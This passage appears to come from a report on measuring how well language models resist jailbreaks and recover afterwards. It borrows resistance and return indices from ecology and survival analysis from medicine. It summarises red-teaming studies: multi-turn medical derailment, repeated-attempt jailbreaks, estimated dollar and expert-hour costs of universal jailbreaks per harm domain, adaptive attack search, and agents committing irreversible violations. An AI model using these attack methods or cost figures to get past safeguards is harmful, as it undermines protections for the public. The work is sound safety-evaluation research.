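| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% |

Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered equally often, but Sonnet failed more often. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick failed about equally often, but DeepSeek was more than four times as likely to recover. Because the user never drops the request, q here measures recovery under continuing pressure.

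Across all eight models, the chance p fell from 53.7 per cent at the first follow-up to 12.1 per cent at the second, while the chance q rose from 7.7 to 19.6 per cent. The easiest conversations to derail had already failed by the second follow-up, so those still safe were harder to derail. The fall in p therefore doesn't mean that the models became more resistant as the conversation went on. Part of the fall reflects a change in the mix of models, as Grok and the two Claude models supplied 42 per cent of the safe conversations before the first follow-up and 68 per cent before the second. But p also fell within single models. For Grok it fell from 22 to 2 per cent, perhaps because the remaining scenarios were ones that Grok handles well.

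The wording of the first follow-up mattered just as much. Among conversations that began safely, 21.5 per cent turned unsafe when the first follow-up was about buying the medicine at a pharmacy, compared with 79.9 per cent when it asked what other people do. A value of p therefore applies to a system under a particular disturbance. It also depends on how the evaluator classifies borderline responses, since counting the leaky ones as unsafe raises the first p from 53.7 to 62.5 per cent.

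Sometimes the definition of the unsafe state fixes q in advance. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) modelled 357 runs of an AI agent on office and technical tasks, using five risk levels from "safe" to "violated". They made the last level permanent because a sent email can't be unsent, which sets q to zero. The long-run unsafe share is then 100 per cent for any p above zero. Their finding that every agent eventually commits a violation if left unsupervised follows largely from this choice. The choice suits irreversible harm, and p can still be estimated from how long agents go without a violation (a survival curve). However, the model can't measure whether an agent's behaviour recovers.

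Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested whether the current state is enough to predict the next one, as the two-state model assumes. A statistical test rejected the assumption, but the loss in accuracy was moderate. Predictions from the current state alone were right 75.3 per cent of the time, against 81.6 per cent with the previous state added and 83.6 per cent with the one before that. Pooling different tasks caused larger errors. From the "mild" risk level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46 per cent across all tasks, but 85 per cent in research and communication tasks and below 5 per cent in system administration and debugging. An evaluator would do better to estimate p and q separately for each kind of task than to add more history to a pooled model.

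### Two indices from ecology

Transition counts require records of whole conversations. An evaluator who has only a few measured rates can use the indices that Van Meerbeek and colleagues adapted from soil ecology. Let R be the reference value, d₀ the size of the largest departure from it, and dᵧ the departure that remains after a standard time. For a pulse disturbance:

Resistance = 1 − 2d₀/(R + d₀)

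Return = 2d₀/(d₀ + dᵧ) − 1

Both indices run from −1 to 1. A resistance of 1 means nothing changed, and a return of 1 means the system is back at its reference value. A return of 0 means the system is as far from that value as it was at its worst. Soil scientists still use the original versions. *Do soil health indicators predict carbon and nitrogen functional stability under drought* gives two of the reasons: a rise and a fall of the same size get the same score, and the indices never become infinite.

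Suppose a service's safe-response rate is normally 0.99, falls to 0.60 during an attack and recovers to 0.90 a day later. The largest drop from normal is 0.39, and the drop remaining after a day is 0.09. Resistance is 1 − 0.78/1.38, or about 0.43. Return is 0.78/0.48 − 1, or 0.625, which corresponds to regaining 77 per cent of the loss.

The return index means little without the standard time. Calculated from system A's average curve alone, the index is 0.05 after one turn, 0.26 after five and 0.78 after twenty. It also mixes p and q, because the curve does.

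### The same data recoded as unsafe rates

The service could equally have reported its unsafe rates, which were 0.01, 0.40 and 0.10. The departures are still 0.39 and 0.09, so return is still 0.625. But resistance to the same attack becomes 1 − 0.78/0.40 = −0.95, which is close to the worst possible score.

Recoding a safe rate as an unsafe rate changes the resistance index because the index compares the departure with the reference value, which goes from 0.99 to 0.01. A departure of 0.39 is less than half of the first reference value but 39 times the second. The index turns negative when a value more than doubles, which an unsafe rate of 0.01 can easily do, while a safe rate of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. The return index compares one departure with another rather than with the reference value, so recoding doesn't change it.

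Recoding can even reverse a ranking. If an attack raises service A's unsafe rate from 0.1 to 2 per cent and service B's from 10 to 20 per cent, their resistance scores are 0.96 and 0.80 when calculated from safe rates, but −0.90 and 0 when calculated from unsafe rates. Service B then ranks higher, even though its unsafe rate is at least ten times service A's both before and during the attack.

Van Meerbeek and colleagues' index for completeness of recovery has the same form as the resistance index, so it has the same problem. If the service never recovered beyond 0.90, its completeness would be 0.83 in one coding and −0.80 in the other.

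Neither coding is wrong. A rise in the unsafe rate from 0.1 to 2 per cent looks trivial under safe-rate coding but is a twentyfold deterioration under unsafe-rate coding, which may be the more sensible choice for a dangerous capability. Anyone who publishes a resistance index should say which coding it uses and give the three underlying rates, so that readers can compute the other version. Scores from different codings shouldn't be compared.

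One alternative is the odds ratio, which gives a change of the same size whether the test counts safe or unsafe responses. In the example, the odds of an unsafe response rise from 1:99 to 2:3, a factor of 66, and the odds of a safe response fall by the same factor. However, the ratio is undefined if a test finds no unsafe responses in the undisturbed condition, which will often happen with a small sample.

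Both indices also ignore the direction of change. Suppose a service normally responds safely 90 per cent of the time, falls to 60 per cent and then reaches 99 per cent after a repair. Its return index is only 0.54, the same as if it had stopped at 81 per cent. Ecologists have good reason to count an overshoot as a departure, since too much algae is as much of a change as too little. For a safety rate, the evaluator should also report the sign of the change.

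### Noise in the low point

Both indices use the largest departure, which is estimated from a limited sample. If the evaluator's measurement at the worst moment is too low by chance, the system looks less resistant than it is. It also looks better at recovering, because it seems to have recovered from a larger drop.

Suppose several identical services each have a true safe rate that falls from 0.99 to 0.60 and returns to 0.90. A sample of 100 conversations at the low point could easily give 0.55 for one service and 0.65 for another. The first reading gives a resistance of 0.38 and a return of 0.66, and the second gives 0.49 and 0.58. Plotted together, the services would appear to show a trade-off between resistance and recovery because of sampling error alone.

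A related problem arises in stroke research. According to the "proportional recovery rule", most stroke survivors regain about 70 per cent of the function they lost, and several studies reported that patients' initial scores explained 80 to 90 per cent or more of the variation in recovery. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, argued that these figures are probably inflated. Recovery is the later score minus the initial one, so the initial score appears on both sides of the comparison. Even if initial and later scores are unrelated and equally spread out, initial score and recovery correlate at about −0.71.

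That result can occur without measurement error, and an upper limit on the scale makes it stronger. In one simulation by Hope and colleagues, every patient gained the same number of points up to the maximum score. When they then shuffled the later scores at random among the patients, initial score and recovery still had a correlation of −0.88. Safe-response rates also have an upper limit. If ten services fall to different low points and all return to about 99 per cent, the ones that fell furthest will have gained the most, simply because the gain is the final rate minus the lowest rate.

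Ecologists have had a similar argument about tree rings. A study of 2,935 sites, summarised by the research centre CREAF, found a trade-off between trends in resistance and recovery from drought among conifers and their relatives. Zheng, Martínez-Vilalta and colleagues (2021) responded with *Disentangling biology from mathematical necessity in twentieth-century gymnosperm resilience trends*, and the original team published a reply.

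For AI services, a simple precaution is to randomly split the conversations sampled at the low point in half, then compute resistance from one half and return from the other. Each estimate becomes noisier, but an unlucky sample no longer affects both. Transition counts have a similar advantage because p comes from conversations that were safe and q from conversations that were unsafe. However, one mislabelled response can still create both a false failure and a false recovery.

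### One score or two

Hodgson and colleagues recommend considering resistance and recovery together. An evaluator can do this by plotting each system as a point, with the impact of the disturbance on one axis and recovery on the other. *Functional thresholds alter the relationship of plant resistance and recovery to drought* uses such a plot for two grassland plants and shows a difference that a single score would have hidden. Recovery generally increased as resistance fell in cocksfoot grass, but in a plantain it was highest at intermediate resistance and declined when resistance was low.

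A single score that combines resistance and recovery often loses one of them. *Low growth resilience to drought is related to future mortality risk* defines resistance as growth during a drought divided by growth before it, and recovery as growth after the drought divided by growth during it. Multiplying the two gives an overall score, but growth during the drought cancels out, so the score is just growth afterwards divided by growth before and doesn't measure the depth of the fall. If a service's safe rate starts at 0.99 and ends at 0.90, the score is 0.91 whether the rate fell to 0.89 or to 0.20 in between. Such a score can still be useful for prediction, and the study links low values to a tree's later risk of dying.

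Other single scores weight resistance and recovery differently. Steadiness over time may mostly reflect resistance, but *Predicting temporal stability and resilience from resistance and recovery* predicts that closeness to the normal level after a disturbance depends at least as much on recovery as on resistance. Choosing a score therefore partly means choosing which component to reward. Krakovská and colleagues list more than twenty indicators of resilience, including two different ones called "resistance".

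Newton (2016), in *Biodiversity Risks of Adopting Resilience as a Policy Goal*, describes the problems that can arise when a vague composite like resilience becomes official policy. Policymakers may like the flexibility, but nobody can tell whether the policy worked, and the word can justify almost anything. For example, English guidance on making native and ancient woodland "more resilient" recommended managing it for timber value and considering tree species new to the country's forests. In Newton's view, this used resilience to climate change as a pretext for traditional forestry that would reduce biodiversity. Newton suggests measuring resistance and recovery instead, since established measures exist for both. An AI company could exploit the same vagueness by calling its service resilient because it suspends accounts quickly, even if the model fails as often as before.

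There is a reasonable case for using a single score. A hospital choosing between two chat services has to pick one, and separate scores for resistance and recovery may favor different services. A single score would also lose little information if resistance and recovery were strongly correlated, a situation in which Radchuk and colleagues (2019) describe stability as having low dimensionality. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, the correlation between p and q across eight models is about −0.9, so the models that failed less also tended to recover more. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only eight models and one type of medical conversation, and a single score would still have hidden the gap in recovery between DeepSeek and Llama.

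The stronger objection is that the right score depends on the harm. If the first unsafe response does all the damage, system A is five times as safe as system B, because it starts a fifth as many unsafe episodes. If a user needs at least ten consecutive unsafe responses to do any harm, B is about nine times as safe as A. A hospital could sensibly use either score, but it would have to base the weighting on the harm it wants to prevent, and it would need p and q to calculate the score.

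## Measuring resistance: how much attack a system withstands

Estimating p, the chance that a system fails, takes repeated attempts. Most tests report only the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of tries, a coarser measure that leaves out how many tries were needed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

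The choice of budget can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an attacker breaks 30 per cent of requests on service A at the first attempt and no more after that, while every attempt on service B has a 5 per cent chance of success. After one attempt, B looks six times as safe. After ten, the attacker has broken 40 per cent of requests on B and still 30 per cent on A. *Fair ASR* (2026) reports that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, so the attacks they compare have different budgets.

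An evaluator can hold the attack fixed and measure how far behaviour departs from the reference condition, as the resistance index does. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the size of the departure and measure the smallest effort that causes it. The effort needed for a first failure measures resistance rather than tolerance, because tolerance concerns a shift to another lasting state, and a model that fails at one turn may be back to normal at the next.

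### Counting attempts until failure

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare how long patients live after different treatments, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. The methods they use, known as survival analysis, also work for jailbreaks. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied them to three small open models. Topol sent each of 60 harmful requests to each model up to ten times, word for word and in a new conversation each time, stopping at the first jailbreak. Models like these choose their words partly at random, so a request can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

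The hazard is the chance that a system fails at the next attack attempt, given that it has not failed so far. If the hazard stays constant at h, the chance of surviving n attempts is (1 − h)ⁿ. With a hazard of 2 per cent, the system has a 13 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts.

On two of the three models, most requests never produced a jailbreak. For those requests, Topol's results show only that a jailbreak would have taken more than ten attempts. Statisticians call such observations censored because they ended before the event of interest occurred. Leaving out censored requests, or recording them as jailbroken on the tenth attempt, would make a model look weaker than it is.

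The Kaplan–Meier method counts each censored request until testing on it stops. For each attempt, it calculates the share of requests still under test that did not produce a jailbreak, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose an evaluator tests ten requests and two produce a jailbreak at the first attempt. The evaluator then runs out of money to continue testing three of the others, and one of the remaining five produces a jailbreak at the second attempt. Estimated survival after two attempts is 8/10 × 4/5, or 0.64. Leaving out the three unfinished requests would give 0.57, and counting them as survivors would give 0.70.

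Each of Topol's tests ran until a jailbreak or the tenth attempt, so the curve is the share of requests that have not yet produced a jailbreak. The method matters more in deployment, where attackers quit or lose their accounts at different points.

| Model | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts | Reported median attempts to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
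| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

Phi-3 Mini failed on about 26 requests in the first five attempts and about five more in the next five attempts. Its average hazard fell from roughly 11 per cent to 3 per cent per attempt. If the hazard had stayed at its early level, 32 per cent of requests would have survived all ten attempts, instead of 48 per cent.

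Phi-3 Mini did not become more resistant, though, because each attempt opened a new conversation and the model had no record of the earlier ones. The easiest requests succeeded first, so the harder ones remained in the test, as probably also happened in Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations. A simple mixture reproduces the figures. If 54 per cent of requests have a 27 per cent chance of working at every attempt and the rest never work, survival is 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten.

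Topol interprets the early failures as a critical window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests monitoring more closely or resetting the conversation then. But a reset couldn't have helped, because the test already started a new conversation every time. Topol also suggests that a model with a rapidly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored use. Such a model seems poorly suited to brief use, because most of the risk comes in the first few attempts.

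The reported medians are easy to misread too. Llama 3.2 has a reported median of two attempts, but it withstood all ten attempts on 90 per cent of requests, so the median can describe only the six requests that succeeded. The median for all 60 requests is more than ten attempts. Phi-3 Mini has the same reported median, but it withstood five attempts on more than half of the requests, so its median for all 60 is between six and ten. Comparing only the reported medians would suggest that the two models are equally easy to jailbreak, but Phi-3 Mini failed on five times as many requests.

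Repeated attempts also increase the effect of labelling errors. A test that stops at the first apparent success gives the automated judge up to ten chances to mistake a refusal for a jailbreak. If the judge made this mistake on 1 per cent of refusals, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on nearly 10 per cent of requests, which is about the rate reported for Llama 3.2. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels on 17 per cent of 749 test cases. Labelling errors could account for much of the failure rate of both Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and the difference between the two models is not statistically significant even before allowing for these errors.

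### Effort in money

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing different attacks, because one attempt may take a second and another an hour. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how much an attacker would have to pay. They look for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one domain.

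The team assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced tester composed another 500 by hand. They used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones per domain, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72.

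Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the composed ones were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first. They assume an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable.

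| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The estimate multiplies the cost of an attempt by the number of attempts per candidate attack and the number of candidates tried before one works. It then corrects for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated attacks.

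The attacker's method can matter more than the choice between Grok and Gemini. An initial screen that a tenth of candidates pass reduces the average number of attempts per candidate from 103 to 17.5. Breaking Grok's chemical safeguards would cost an attacker an estimated $719 without the screen and $102 with it. An expert would presumably pay even less than $102, since 77 per cent of the composed attacks were universal against Grok, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones.

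FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one of these results. It reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report counts an attack as universal if it works in a single domain, and found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

The number of universal jailbreaks is probably an underestimate, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, the automated judges counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to reach a measured 75 per cent. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67 per cent. These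 errors can't fully explain the missing biological jailbreaks, because ten composed attacks passed the test against the older Grok 4.3. The judges may also miss fewer of the clearest successes. Still, the result in biology may reflect the judges' errors as well as the safeguards.

The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost.

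### Effort in expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak took ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, both tests concerned biological misuse. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack.

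Safeguards can also vary in strength within a single model. Davies gives an example in which a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. A single figure for the whole model would not show this difference.

Expert time reflects skill and ingenuity, which a count of attempts leaves out, but it also depends on what the experts already know. The ten-minute attack was quick because someone else had already published it. AISI's testers have also had access that ordinary attackers lack. In one collaboration described by OpenAI, they had unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, could read the safety monitors' reasoning, and could get some protections switched off. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

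Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". Part of the problem is luck, since each figure appears to come from a single search. If discoveries came at a constant rate, one search that took seven hours would be compatible with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. Repeating the search with several independent teams would narrow this range, but experts are expensive to hire.

More recent results are also measured in hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, OpenAI mitigated those specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further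 testing to uncover similar ones.

### Effort in computation

Computation is easier to standardise than expert time. OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This figure measures the developer's search effort, not the effort an attacker needs.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They plotted the share of requests on which an attack succeeded against the average computation used, and reported the computation needed to succeed on half. They tested open models with three attacks of up to ten steps each. One applied ready-made templates, another used a second model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the third used the target model's weights to search for effective text.

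Their results show why an evaluator needs to test more than one attack. With the weight-based search, breaking half of the requests took twenty times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested as on the smallest. With templates, it took less than three times as much, and templates still broke 94 per cent of requests on the largest model within ten steps. An evaluator who tested only the weight-based search would have concluded that larger models are much harder to jailbreak.

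The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each step of the weight-based search takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Most of the twentyfold increase therefore comes from the extra computation per step rather than from additional steps. An attacker running the search on their own hardware would need that extra computation, but it is only weak evidence that the larger model refuses better. The fall in success within ten steps, from 99 to 73 per cent, is better evidence of that.

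The curves can also cross. When an attacker model rewrote the prompts, a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training was easier to break than the original on small budgets and harder on large ones. Templates broke nearly the same share of requests on both versions within ten steps, while the weight-based search broke 36 per cent on the original and 67 per cent on the safety-trained version. Testing only one attack at one budget would have missed some of these differences.

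Where an attack never broke half of the requests, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation needed to do so as infinite. It would be more accurate to record it as censored, meaning that it is known only to exceed the amount tested. On one version of the Tulu 3 model, the rewriting attack had broken 42 per cent of requests by the tenth step and might have passed half with a few more steps.

The best unit depends on what the attacker lacks. A cost of $102 means little to a beginner with plenty of time unless ready-made software is available, while a criminal group with skilled staff may care mainly about expert hours. Reporting the number of attempts alongside another unit would help readers convert between the two.

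### Static and adaptive attacks

The FAR.AI tests used only static attacks, which an evaluator writes in advance and does not change in response to the target. An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to adjust the next attempt. In Holling's picture of a bowl with a notch in its rim, this attacker looks for the notch instead of pushing the ball in directions chosen beforehand.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models. Static disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in 0.17 per cent of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. In the adaptive attacks, an attacker model generated branching variations of each prompt and pursued the most promising ones. These attacks succeeded for 8.5 per cent of 7,826 requests on Opus 4.8 and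 5.0 per cent on Fable 5. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

The 5 per cent success rate of Franco's search is consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI looked for a single attack that works on most requests in a domain, whereas Franco's search could tailor an attack to each request.

In a matched part of the study, Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44 per cent of the attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often, on 9.7 and 10.1 per cent of attempts. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under this attack comes from not answering. An empty reply still prevents harm, so it can reasonably count as resistance, but the evaluator should check how often ordinary users also get no answer.

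Static tests can greatly overstate how well new defences resist attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and others designed attacks around 12 published defences and bypassed them more than 90 per cent of the time. Earlier evaluations had reported almost no failures. Developers can train against known attacks, so a low success rate for those attacks may reflect that training more than general resistance.

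### When no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails still puts an upper limit on the share of attacks that would succeed. If the true share is s, the chance that n random attacks all fail is (1 − s)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when s is about 3/n, so after n failures an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 3/n. For FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, the limit is 0.3 per cent. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could still work. The limit assumes that the judges would have recognised a success.

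The entries listed as more than $14,200 in the cost table come from the same rule. Timm and colleagues say they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, but the calculation sets a lower limit only on the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,420. The figure is also the same for every combination of model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it can't be used to rank them.

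More importantly, the limit applies only to the attacks in the pool. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had developed one in six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, and the update may have stopped that attack, or FAR.AI's pool may not have contained that kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that finding no failures in alignment tests, which examine a model's own behaviour, does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

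### Why these tests end too soon to measure recovery

Topol's models began every attempt in a new conversation, so they had nothing to recover from. Tests that continue a single conversation could measure recovery, but they usually stop at the first success. In *ADVERSA*, for example, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacker model pursue five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation for each goal and model. Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds, and a panel of three models judged the responses.

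Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. The reported average of 1.25 rounds has the same problem as Topol's medians, because it leaves out the 11 conversations that survived. The hazard was 20 per cent in the first round, 8 per cent in the second, and zero over the remaining 88 rounds.

In this case the models could see the earlier rounds, so the falling hazard might mean that they became more guarded. Owiredu-Ashley found that the surviving conversations settled into firmer refusals, which fits this explanation. But the easiest combinations of goal and model may have failed first, and one conversation per combination isn't enough to separate the two explanations. An evaluator could test this by sending the late-round messages in new conversations. If they worked more often there, the earlier rounds had probably made the models more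 guarded.

In three rounds against Gemini, the attacker model refused to write an attack. These rounds still count as ones Gemini survived, which exaggerates its resistance. A survival estimate should count only the rounds in which an attack reached the target.

Owiredu-Ashley ends each conversation once the judges confirm a jailbreak, and Ehghaghi and colleagues also stop their attacks at the first success. In the two-state model, such records can be used to estimate p but not q, because they are the same whether the model would have refused at the next turn or kept complying for another fifty.

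## Measuring recovery within a conversation

To estimate q, the chance per turn that an unsafe conversation becomes safe again, a test has to continue after the first unsafe response. Sorokoletova and colleagues, who presented their study at an AAAI 2026 workshop, know of no earlier work that focused mainly on this kind of recovery.

Researchers gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian text. The students could use any kind of adversarial prompt, in one message or several, to get the model to produce biased statements, private information or harmful advice. The researchers kept 597 of the 1,364 resulting conversations. They dropped tasks that did not fit their guard model's categories, such as extracting Minerva-7B's hidden instructions. When a student had tried several versions of one attack, the researchers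 kept only the longest and most refined.

Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, then labelled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe. Sorokoletova and colleagues call the sequence of labels a safety trajectory. In one example, a student used a role-playing prompt to ask for racial insults. The guard model labelled the first four of the seven responses unsafe, the fifth safe, the sixth unsafe and the seventh safe.

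This conversation contains two recoveries. "Misalignment length" is the number of turns from an unsafe response to the next safe one, so it is four turns for the first failure and one for the second. "Recovery duration" is the number of turns the model then stays safe for. Both recoveries lasted only one turn. The first was "temporary" because the model failed again, and the second was "absolute" because it lasted until the conversation ended.

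Sorokoletova and colleagues also distinguish two recovery paths. On the upper path, the model responds safely to an unsafe prompt, and on the lower path, to a safe one. Both recoveries in the example took the lower path, so the model never refused anything. The published averages combine the two paths, even though the lower one is much weaker evidence of recovery.

The researchers ran the analysis with two sizes of Llama Guard 3, which have about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

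| | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe response | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, conversations with a recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| Conversations with more than one recovery | 19 | 5 |
| Recoveries in total | 124 | 73 |
| Mean misalignment length | 1.63 turns | 2.14 turns |
| Mean recovery duration | 3.69 turns | 2.34 turns |

Sorokoletova and colleagues report recoveries as a share of all 597 conversations, which gives 14.6 and 11.1 per cent. The table shows them as a share of unsafe conversations instead, because a conversation that never failed had nothing to recover from.

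### Conversations that ended too soon

Minerva recovered in 87 of the 202 unsafe conversations, or 43 per cent, but this is not the chance that it recovers from a failure. The students generally moved on to a new task once they thought an attack had worked, so many of the other 115 unsafe conversations probably ended before the model could recover. The 87 conversations with a recovery averaged 9.8 turns, while the remaining 510 conversations averaged about three.

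Mean misalignment length, by contrast, makes recovery look faster than it was because it includes only failures that ended in a recovery. It leaves out the censored ones, just as Topol's medians left out the requests that never produced a jailbreak.

The effect on q could be large. With the smaller guard model, the 124 completed failures lasted 1.63 turns on average, so they contained about 200 unsafe turns, 124 of which were followed by a safe response. If all 115 unrecovered conversations ended at their first unsafe response, q would be about 61 per cent. If each continued for three more unsafe turns, that would add 345 failures to recover, and q would be about 23 per cent. Counting the transitions in each conversation, including the unfinished ones, would show which figure is closer.

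### False recoveries

Labelling errors can make a conversation appear to recover when it hasn't. Suppose a model gives only unsafe responses after it first fails, and a guard model misses 20 per cent of them. The chance that the guard model labels all of the next four responses correctly is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. In the other 59 per cent of cases, the conversation appears to recover within four turns. The average misalignment length in those cases would be 2.2 turns, close to the 2.14 turns measured for Minerva with the larger guard model.

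False alarms have a similar effect. If a guard model wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe responses, a safe ten-turn conversation has a 40 per cent chance of containing an apparent failure. The guard will usually label the next response correctly, so the failure will seem to last one turn. Labelling errors can therefore make a model that never fails, or one that never recovers, look like one that fails and recovers quickly.

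Sorokoletova and colleagues checked the guard models against the challenge organisers' own labels. They counted Llama Guard as judging a conversation unsafe if it flagged even one response. The smaller guard model agreed with the organisers on 77 per cent of conversations and the larger one on 70 per cent. The organisers judged only whether each attack had succeeded overall, so these figures don't give error rates per response.

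The breakdown of the agreement suggests that false alarms were common. If it covers all 597 conversations, the organisers had recorded a successful attack in only about 74 of the conversations that the smaller guard model flagged, and a failed attack in the other 128 or so. Some of those 128 may contain an unsafe response that didn't give the student what the task required, but others are probably false alarms. The larger guard model flagged 193 conversations, and the organisers had recorded a success in only about 64 of them. These counts are approximate, since the published percentages work out to 83 successful attacks in one comparison and 116 in the other.

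The choice of guard model also changed which failures seemed easiest to recover from. Among the five types of harm with enough recoveries to compare, hate speech had the shortest misalignment length under the smaller guard model (1.25 turns) and the longest under the larger one (2.63 turns). Sorokoletova and colleagues average over both guard models and place hate speech among the types with the strongest recovery, but this reversal makes that ranking hard to trust. They describe their results as preliminary and recommend that future studies have people label each turn.

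Better judges reduce the problem but do not remove it. Two physicians labelled 400 of the medical conversations that Jamil and Schmitt studied, so the automated judge's recoveries can be checked one by one. The physicians found 46 conversations that went from an unsafe second response to a safe third one. The judge found 40, of which 33 were among the physicians' 46. About one in six of its recoveries was therefore false, even though it labelled only 3 per cent of truly unsafe responses as safe. Its agreement with the physicians, adjusted for chance, was 0.74 for recoveries and 0.85 for whether a conversation contained any unsafe response. A recovery is harder to identify because the judge has to label two responses correctly.

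This report proposes counting a recovery only after two safe labels in a row. With a 20 per cent miss rate and independent errors, this simple precaution lowers the chance of a false recovery within four turns from 59 to about 10 per cent. It would also discard real recoveries that last only one turn. Errors may not be independent, since a guard model that misses one harmful passage may well miss the next one on the same subject. Statistical corrections for the overall unsafe share, which a later section covers, would not correct the recovery measurement, because recovery depends on the order of the labels as well as their number.

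### Recovery inside one response

Zhang and colleagues measure recovery as the share of unsafe reasoning traces that still end in a safe answer. This rate has little of the censoring that affects the Minerva study, where a user can leave a conversation before the model recovers, because a model normally gives an answer once it has started reasoning.

Self-ReSET is a training method in which a model practises continuing from its own unsafe reasoning. The requests come from a set of 3,000, half harmful and half harmless. A guard model labels each token (a word or part of one), and two unsafe labels in a row count as a failure. The software keeps only the 256 most recent fragments of unsafe reasoning, so that they resemble the model's current mistakes. The model writes 16 continuations of each fragment. On harmless requests, it is rewarded only for a safe answer that is not a refusal, which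 stops it from learning to refuse everything.

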